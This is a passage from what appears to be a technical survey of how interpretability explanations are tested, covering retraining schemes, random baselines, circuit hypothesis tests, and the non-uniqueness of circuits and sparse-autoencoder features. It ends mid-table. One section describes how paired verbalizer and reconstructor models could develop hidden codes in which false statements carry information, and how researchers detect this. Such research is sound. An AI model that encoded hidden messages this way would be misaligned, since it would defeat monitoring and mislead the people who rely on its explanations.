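A pass is weaker evidence that the features are complete when the retrained part can compute more for itself. If that part has no limits, the raw input, such as a list of pixel values, always passes as a complete set of features, because the input determines everything the network does.

Suppose a network must output whether two random bits differ. One of its layers has already computed the answer, but the researcher's list of features for that layer includes only the two bits. A linear readout of the listed features can be right in at most three of the four cases, or 75%. A readout with a small hidden layer can reach 100% by comparing the bits itself, which hides the omission of the feature the network computed.

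*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) builds this concern into its evaluation of feature-finding methods. One of its scores is highest when simple classifiers can predict every concept accurately from the features, and lower when this requires more powerful classifiers. The score distinguishes information that is easy to read from information that a classifier has to compute, though the network may not use either.

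| What training can change | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| A large new network | The features contain enough information, in some form |
| A linear readout | The information is available without much further computation |
| A map into the original network | The later layers can use the information after translation |
| Nothing | The later layers can use the features as they stand |

Training a curve detector on the outputs of line detectors would show that those outputs contain enough information to find curves. Writing the curve detector's weights by hand also shows that the author knows how to combine the outputs. It is weaker evidence of this if the author keeps adjusting the weights until the responses match the original's, because that is partly a form of training.

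### Removing inputs and retraining

Retraining also has a use that ablation lacks. When a researcher greys out part of a picture, a classifier may fail because the information is gone, or because it has never seen such a picture. This is a version of the spoofing problem from the section on ablation. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to separate the two, which they called *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. It tests methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a network's answer:

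1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, for example 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and test it on the altered test images.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after the removal of random pixels.

A better ranking should cause a larger drop in accuracy. The new network has seen the replacement colour throughout training and can learn that it carries no information, so the altered images are not unusual for it.

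A standard classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were removed, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining was therefore not due to a loss of information.

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 inputs were informative, and ranked the useless inputs first. Without retraining, removing the top-ranked inputs damaged accuracy, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they began removing the informative inputs.

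On real images, three widely used ranking methods did no better than random rankings under ROAR, and often did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy rankings did much better. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one the ranking was meant to explain, and that accuracy may not fall until all copies of redundant information are removed.

The same scheme fails badly when applied to the hidden units of the three-unit network. If we remove h1 and h2 and retrain the output layer, it can use h3 and remain 100% accurate. ROAR would therefore score h1 and h2 as unimportant, although they are the only units the original network uses.

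In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue that popular methods get poor results because ROAR requires a good explanation to find everything relevant to the task, whereas an explanation describes only what one trained network uses. If that network ignored some informative pixels, those pixels stay in the image and the new network learns from them.

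They also identify what they call the *sign issue*. Many ranking methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the answer, and these pixels remain because ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first. Suppose a network treats fur as stronger evidence for "dog" than for "cat". Fur then has a positive score in dog pictures, where ROAR removes it, and a negative score in cat pictures, where ROAR leaves it. The removal creates a clue that the original data did not contain, because fur now appears only on cats, and the new network can use it to recognise them almost perfectly.

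A feature can have a negative score even if it raises the network's raw score for the right class. If three classes start with equal raw scores, each has a probability of 33%. A feature that adds 1 to the raw score of the right class and 2 to each of the others reduces the probability of the right class to 16%.

Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's last layer. The earlier layers stay fixed, so they can't learn new features from the kept pixels. This also makes the test about 100 times faster than retraining the whole network.

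Their evidence for the change is partly circular. On three small datasets, the new scheme ranked integrated gradients first, and they count this as a success because there are theoretical reasons to prefer it. On a larger image transformer, integrated gradients did no better than random. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and found that this distinguished poorly between methods.

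### Turning activations into text and back

The newest of these tests uses written explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models as a pair, both starting as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* describes a single activation in English, and the *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

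The pair first learned from summaries Claude wrote of the texts that produced the activations. After this warm start, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Further training raised this to 60% to 80% for three Claude models.

Anthropic has used the descriptions to look for problems in new models before release. In some experiments it also tested whether the model uses the information they contain. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write a line rhyming with "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activation. About half the time, this changed how Claude's line ended, usually to "mouse" or "house". This is evidence that the model uses the information in the description, which the reconstruction score alone can't provide.

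The reconstruction objective does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a code in which an odd word choice or the order of the paragraphs stands for something else. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in the final versions. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or reordering their points lowered the score only slightly.

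These checks can detect a code that depends on exact wording or order, but not one in which a false statement reliably stands for something else. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in all five standard training runs of small artificial systems where the true content of every activation was known. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the statements in the affected categories influenced the result. With a separately trained reconstructor, only 8% to 23% did, while true statements kept their influence. Replacing the reconstructor is therefore a useful test for private codes.

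Dingeto also tested a publicly released pair for Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false one. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that is present. But the score changed little under paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to reflect the text's general subject more than its details.

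*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an even more direct test, in which Claude wrote false summaries for the warm start. The resulting pair explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal pair, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Many of the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. A pair that learned only from the paragraph about the last word reached 67%.

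The same experiments show that training removes some superfluous content. When every summary used for the warm start ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 steps of the later training. The descriptions had a length limit, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. False claims that vary with the activation can help it, so the length limit doesn't lead training to remove them.

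These experiments used a small model and little data, and most claims in even the normal pair's descriptions were implausible. The descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 were considerably more plausible than the small pair's, though they explained less of the variance (61%). About 64% of their claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of their claims about details were.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a text identifies an activation, just as a serial number can identify a machine without describing how it works. For example, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a similar system by Chalnev picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better than the descriptions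 at sorting the same activations into categories.

More training doesn't necessarily close this gap. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) followed twelve training runs on Qwen3-8B. Every measure of usefulness improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace such information with details that help reconstruction more. Rewarding true claims for 50 more steps at the end made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

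## Comparing an explanation with random baselines

Matching the full network on every input is weak evidence for a circuit if a randomly chosen circuit usually does the same. In the three-unit network under zero ablation, a random one-unit circuit is fully faithful two-thirds of the time, because h1 or h2 alone gives 100% accuracy and h3 alone gives 50%. Every pair of units contains h1 or h2 and is fully faithful, so the correct circuit, {h1, h2}, scores no higher than a random pair.

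The table compares three circuits with all circuits of the same size, including themselves.

| Circuit | Accuracy alone | Circuits that do at least as well | Accuracy without it | Circuits whose removal does at least as much damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 100% | 2 of 3 | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| h3 | 50% | 3 of 3 | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| h1, h2 | 100% | 3 of 3 | 50% | 1 of 3 |

Only the removal test makes {h1, h2} stand out. A circuit can also be far better than random and still be incomplete. Suppose the network had 97 more idle units like h3. A randomly chosen unit would then be faithful only 2% of the time, so {h1} would easily beat chance even though it omits the backup in h2.

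### Hypothesis tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* introduced the formal version of this comparison for circuits. Each of its tests has a null hypothesis, the claim the researchers try to refute, and a reference distribution, the distribution of results expected if that claim is true.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Reference | The circuit passes if the null |
|---|---|---|---|
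| Equivalence | The circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input | A fair coin, with a tolerance of 10 points | survives |
| Independence | The model's performance without the circuit is unrelated to its normal performance | The same scores, paired at random | survives |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing a superfluous one, in over 90% of comparisons | Connections on random paths added to the circuit | survives for every connection |
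| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | 100 random circuits | is refuted |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | 100 random circuits | is refuted |

The researchers tested two circuits compiled from known programs and four that others had discovered in transformers. The compiled circuits passed all three strict tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which picks a plausible end year for a war, failed all three. Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, or a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, has little effect on faithfulness.

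All four discovered circuits did better when compared with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The documentation circuit failed this removal test when the random circuits could also include its own connections.

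Passing a strict test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that the researchers failed to reject the null hypothesis, which is more likely when they have little data. They did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The minimality test removes one connection at a time, so under zero ablation it would classify both h1 and h2 as superfluous.

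Later studies have adopted the comparison with random circuits of equal size. In one, by Makou and colleagues, each of 75 circuits beat 100 random sets of connections. But this comparison can make a circuit found by a search look better than it is. If a search tries 100 useless circuits and keeps the best, the chance that the winner ranks in the top 5% of random circuits is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore repeats the entire search after exchanging labels within pairs of examples, and compares the real result with the results of those searches. According to the paper, even a result that beats them may not be minimal or unique.

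### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can build a random baseline for a dictionary by preventing part of the SAE from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in three ways on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary's directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
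- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.

They proposed the soft-frozen version after noticing that an SAE's reconstruction nearly stopped improving after 5% of training, when most directions had hardly moved. These are the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at a time:

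| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test uses a single latent to classify texts, for example by sentiment, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing test changes latents so that the model's answers place Paris in Japan, for example, but still give French as the language Parisians speak. Korznikov and colleagues also measured interpretability. One language model described each latent, and a second used the description to predict which passages activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

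Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The soft-frozen SAE roughly does, but its directions are only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can consist of 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times a learned one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the learned part to at most 0.31. Under that limit, variance explained fell to 0.69, but probing accuracy was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the looser limit.

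The fully frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction. Across both models, full training explained significantly more variance than the frozen variants in all 30 comparisons. It did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also found that SAEs with random directions left more variance unexplained in every setting, even though they used more active latents.

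Some baselines may appear to match the trained SAEs because the measures are weak. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one set of frozen-decoder SAEs explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAEs. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore only about 0.05 above the score for doing nothing, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is about 0.22 above it.

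The tests are also noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reran standard tests on an SAE for the same layer of Gemma and found that two single runs of the one-latent probing test must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The trained SAE's lead over the frozen decoder was 0.029, which was not statistically significant. Scores on two other measures, which test whether removing a few latents affects only the intended concept, got worse during training at some settings, so an untrained SAE would score better than a trained one.

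When a trained and a partly random SAE get the same score, we can't conclude from the score that training found the right features, or that both dictionaries are equally bad. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs, though they also tested directly whether SAEs recover the right features, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

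### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the SAE. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a latent, they gave a language model the latent's description and some texts with marked tokens, and asked it which marks fitted the description.

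In many settings, especially in the larger models, latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

One possible reason is that text has structure before any network processes it. Suppose an input vector is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z contains their strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the few active entries of z. Similarly, if the weights into h1, h2 and h3 were random, each unit would hold some multiple of x, so "this unit tracks x" would correctly describe all three before any training.

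Given these results, a high average interpretability score does not show that the SAE has found something the network learned. SAEs may still find more in trained networks than in random copies. Heap and colleagues explicitly leave this possibility open, and one of their measures suggests that they do. Latents in the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas latents in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth.

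Defenders of SAEs gave a similar explanation. In the online thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter points out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, which would raise the scores for random networks. The commenter's example of something an SAE wouldn't find in an untrained transformer is a latent that tracks position in the text. The thread also quotes a control from Anthropic's 2023 work on dictionaries, in which the researchers used random weights and found many single-token features but could make little sense of the others. The defenders give good reasons to think that SAEs find learned structure, but they also concede that the average score doesn't measure it.

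Other methods can beat this baseline. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions without training a dictionary. The method's average score was 0.80 on a trained Qwen model and 0.61 on a randomised copy, where none of 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75.

### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate.

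Researchers would first specify which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure a wrong answer. The risk of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. They would then report three things:

1. *Residual risk*, the lowest risk that any explanation of the permitted kind achieves. If it is high, none of them is adequate, even if the best one is far better than chance.
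2. *Uncertainty*, meaning how much the explanation changes with new inputs, random seeds or analysis choices.
3. *A comparison with a null*. Researchers apply the same method to B randomised networks and compute p = (1 + the number that score at least as well) / (B + 1). If the real network beats all of 20 randomised ones, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

In the three-unit network, suppose each permitted explanation keeps a single unit and sets the others to zero. If we ask only what the network outputs, {h1} is always right and the residual risk is zero. Suppose we also ask what the network outputs when h1 is forced to 1 and what it outputs when h2 is forced to 1, giving all three questions equal weight. The network outputs 1 in both new cases, but {h1} ignores h2, so it gets the last question wrong whenever x is 0. Its risk is 1/6, and no single unit does better. The residual risk therefore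 shows that a one-unit explanation is inadequate, provided the researcher asks about both units.

*Dead Salmons* compared probes on the language model BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies of it. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. When classifying sentiment, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. When classifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available in the token embeddings.

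The proposal requires researchers to state which question they chose, but it doesn't stop them from choosing one that favours their preferred explanation. It exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to generate hypotheses. The comparison can take little compute, because some nulls need at most one run of the network.

### Which baseline suits which claim

| Claim | Baseline | Question left open by beating it |
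|---|---|---|
| The circuit is unusually faithful or important for its size | Random circuits of equal size | Does the circuit omit a backup? |
| The dictionary's directions are better than arbitrary ones | Random dictionaries with as many active latents | Does the network use the directions? |
| Training produced the structure | The same architecture with random weights | Does the structure affect the behaviour? |
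| The result depends on the particular labels or descriptions | The same analysis with shuffled labels | Would another description fit as well? |

A baseline can also narrow a claim without refuting it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect the effects of fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. A random dictionary detected them just as strongly, so the effects were real, but detecting them did not require the SAE's trained dictionary. The paper tested only one random dictionary, so it does not claim that any dictionary would work.

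Shuffled labels are useful when a feature might respond to almost everything. *SAE-Audit* (2026) gave each feature a name and tested the feature on passages written for that name. Random directions and neurons could do well on this test because they are active on almost any text. When tested on passages written for a different feature's name, the random directions and neurons still passed 36% to 66% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for SAE latents.

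*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that random directions and shuffled labels test different things. The paper fits a direction in activation space to labelled examples, then changes activations along it. A random direction drawn to resemble real activations tests whether any typical direction would change the output. Refitting the direction to shuffled labels tests whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect. A fitted direction could change the output more than every random one merely because fitting tends to find influential directions, and only the shuffled-label test would detect this.

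## Whether more than one explanation passes the same tests

In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to interpretability, where an explanation of a given behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given set of criteria. A researcher who reports finding "the concepts" a network uses is assuming identifiability, because a different list that passed the same tests could equally be called "the concepts". Reporting "a useful set of concepts" avoids that assumption.

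Under zero ablation, {h1} and {h2} are both smallest faithful circuits in the three-unit network, and they have no units in common. The statements "h1 is sufficient" and "h2 is sufficient" are both true, so they don't conflict. A problem arises when a researcher concludes that the network copies x through h1, since the same evidence supports the same conclusion about h2. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places.

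### Searching small networks exhaustively

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough to test every circuit by running it without the rest of the network, and 85 circuits made no errors. They then listed every way of interpreting a circuit's units as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit.

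They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for circuits with their readings, and from 8 to 3,700 for matched algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

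Some of this ambiguity arises because making no errors is a weak criterion, which a circuit can meet while failing Wang and colleagues' tests of completeness and minimality. But a weak criterion can't explain all of it, because 159 candidates met the demanding criterion of perfect interchange accuracy. Preferring sparser explanations didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2

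In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ambiguity in pretrained language models. Their search learns which of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections to keep while setting the others to zero. It rewards small, accurate circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

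On the indirect-object task, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each 100% accurate. They share 96 connections, which is 4.1% of all the connections that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, paired circuits overlapped by between 5% and 11%.

The circuits are less separate than these figures suggest. The indirect-object pair shares 64% of its components, so the two circuits differ mostly in how they connect the same components. Without the penalty, two runs overlapped by 18.5% on this task and by 20% to 26% on the others. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, close to guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. The second circuit evidently does not work as an independent backup. It may need the 96 shared connections,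 or the rest of the model may interfere with it.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a common core by narrowing the connections that recurred across many runs to a single path of three connections, which was 86.7% accurate on its own. The path goes from the input through the first feed-forward block and head 7 of layer 10 to the output. Removing any one of these connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

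That head appears to be one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to. Nothing on the path directs its attention, so it may attend evenly to the whole prompt and lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary". If so, the path solves the task with a shortcut that works only because everything else is set to zero.

### The theorem behind them

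Chen and colleagues also prove that low-overlap pairs must exist under certain assumptions. The main one is that each connection adds a fixed contribution to the outputs, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' contributions. The effect on a test set is then a list of D numbers, one for each output on each prompt. If we round each number to a multiple of δ, the number of possible lists is at most

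(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

where s is the number of connections in a circuit, B is the largest contribution a connection can make, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more circuits of size s than possible lists, at least two circuits must have the same list, so their outputs differ by at most δ. If there are enough more, two of these circuits must also have few connections in common. A small difference in outputs doesn't change the answer when the model prefers that answer by a wide margin.

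The counting argument weakens as the test set grows, because the number of possible lists of outputs grows exponentially. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 156 removable connections and therefore at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. A test that records two logits on each of 78 prompts allows at least 2¹⁵⁶ lists, at which point the argument guarantees nothing. The counting also shows only that two circuits' outputs are close to each other, so the theorem has to assume that they stay close to the full model's. The experiments are better evidence than the proof that real models have several faithful circuits.

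Searches for an alternative circuit don't always find one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how four models represent whether something is alive, then removed each model's circuit and repeated the search. The best new circuits recovered almost nothing. But the repeated search excluded every connection in the first circuit, so it could not find an alternative that reuses a few of them, as Chen and colleagues' second circuit does.

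### Varying the analyst's choices

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether a second competent analyst would file a compatible statement if a provider used a circuit to meet this requirement.

Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make: the search method, the ablation, the altered prompts, the performance measure, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. All the options came from published implementations. A fixed program classified each circuit as lying mainly in early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed.

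The study ran 15,840 combinations of choices on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them gave a circuit that met the threshold and so produced a claim. The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs of circuits, and the median pair shared 4% of their connections. The most common claim (early and distributed) made up 41.1% of the total, and the next (late and sparse) made up 28.5%. Mahale regards these two claims as contradictory. They are as worded, but Wang and colleagues' circuit has important heads in both early and late layers, so each claim could describe part of the same mechanism.

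Mahale proposes that a claim should be fit to file only if

n / N ≥ 1 − α

where n is the number of combinations that yield the claim, N is the number that yield any claim, and α is the share of disagreement a regulator will tolerate. Even at the loosest tolerance Mahale considered, 20%, the most common claim needed a share of 80% and had 41.1%. Fixing the performance measure, the most influential choice, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. Fixing the random seed made almost no difference.

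Much of the disagreement was about size. Among circuits with equal numbers of connections, 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits disagreed, compared with 42.3% of pairs of random circuits, so discovered circuits are more stable than random ones. Random circuits had appeared more stable when sizes were not matched, because a large random circuit touches every component and always produces the same claim. When Mahale also dropped size from the claim, leaving only the layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed.

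The study covers only one model and one task, and one of the four performance measures accounts for 52% of the combinations that survived. But the filing rule doesn't depend on these results, and a regulator can apply it without deciding which analyst was right.

### One mechanism or several

Disagreement between circuits would matter less if they were all samples of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues argue that this is true of their 75 circuits for repeating a token, which they see as drawn from a class of equivalent circuits. Searching separately on tokens that were rare or common in the training data gave different circuits, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Activations were also interchangeable between rare and common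 tokens.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six models where ablation had confirmed that the rules used different components, the tests detected a difference in how the circuits behaved.

Mahale replies that the circuits in the multi-specification study don't behave alike. Two circuits agreed on whether they got a prompt right 60.3% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects such a figure for chance:

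κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.015, which implies that chance alone would give agreement of 59.7%. The circuits succeeded on almost unrelated sets of prompts.

The reply is weaker than it looks. A third of these circuits have only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time. Circuits that barely do the task will agree only by chance, however the model works. The most accurate circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, also had a kappa below 0.05, but two versions of one mechanism could easily make their few errors on different prompts. Makou and colleagues test the mechanism more directly by swapping activations, though only for circuits found by one method on narrow tasks.

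The apparent conflict between Makou and colleagues' large core and Chen and colleagues' tiny one comes partly from their different thresholds. Makou and colleagues kept connections found in most conditions, while Chen and colleagues kept only those found in all 20 runs. A connection that appears in 90% of runs has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20.

Circuits that pass the same test may also differ in quality. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four search methods 30 times per task, on tasks with a reference circuit, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. The circuit with the better faithfulness score sometimes did worse on behaviour held out from the search. In such cases a further test can distinguish the candidates, so the explanation was less ambiguous than it appeared from faithfulness alone.

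### Dictionaries from different seeds and sizes

Feature dictionaries raise the same question. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, and counted the pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs for Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of their latents, and two for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

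Even with nine SAEs from separate runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these latents had good descriptions, so a single dictionary probably misses some interpretable features. Overlap increased with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It was also higher for SAEs trained with a penalty on the strength of latents than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose advise treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

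Dictionary size also changes the result. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines canonical units as unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). To test completeness, the researchers added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Adding a latent that repeats information the smaller SAE already has usually makes the reconstruction worse. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information that the larger one captured.

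Leask and colleagues tested whether an SAE's latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger SAEs therefore add new features but also combine old ones, much as feature splitting turns "French" into "French recipes". Leask and colleagues don't rule out canonical units, but they doubt that larger SAEs alone will find them, and they suggest choosing a size to suit the task.

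Latents can differ between training runs without information being lost. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction only slightly, and much less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

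The unstable latents differed from run to run but spanned largely the same space. The activations seem to determine this space but not how to divide it into features. Rotations create the same ambiguity even in a dictionary with perfect reconstruction. Two such dictionaries could both describe the space completely, and neither would be the only correct list of features.

### The case for atomic features

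Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a true list may exist and that SAEs recover part of it. They assume that a model represents an input x as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where the a's are directions and the z's are non-negative feature strengths. They prove that this dictionary is unique, in a sense explained below, if three conditions hold:

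1. At most K of the M features are active on any input.
2. The directions are distinct enough that nobody could confuse one set of K active features with another.
3. Every set of K features occurs together on some inputs, in sufficiently varied strengths.

No other dictionary of the same size that also satisfies the second condition can then represent every input exactly with K active features. To represent every input exactly, a dictionary of any size needs at least K active features on some inputs, and a smaller one needs at least 2K.

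The third condition is the most doubtful. It fails in the earlier example of languages and topics, because no text is in two languages. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the 1,000-entry dictionary, which is an exact and sparser alternative to the 70-entry one.

Real SAEs are too small to list every feature, so Peng and colleagues also prove a *recovery principle*. Suppose an SAE has m entries, the right number of active latents and nearly the lowest possible error. It then recovers every feature i for which

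pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is how often feature i is active, T(m) is the total frequency of all features except the m most common, and C is a constant. The data must also include inputs that separate any two features. Larger dictionaries should therefore contain the common features from smaller ones, plus rarer features.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of features certain to be recovered grows only as the square root of m. SAEs recovered far more features than this in simulations.

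Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the median share was 1% and the maximum was 15%.

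They also found one case where feature splitting reversed. A feature for words starting with "a" became less distinct in medium-sized SAEs, then returned in the largest ones. Allowing the smaller SAEs more active latents removed the effect, which suggests that too strict a limit on their number had caused the splitting.

### What the stability figures measure

| Source | SAE | What varied | Share matched |
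|---|---|---|---|
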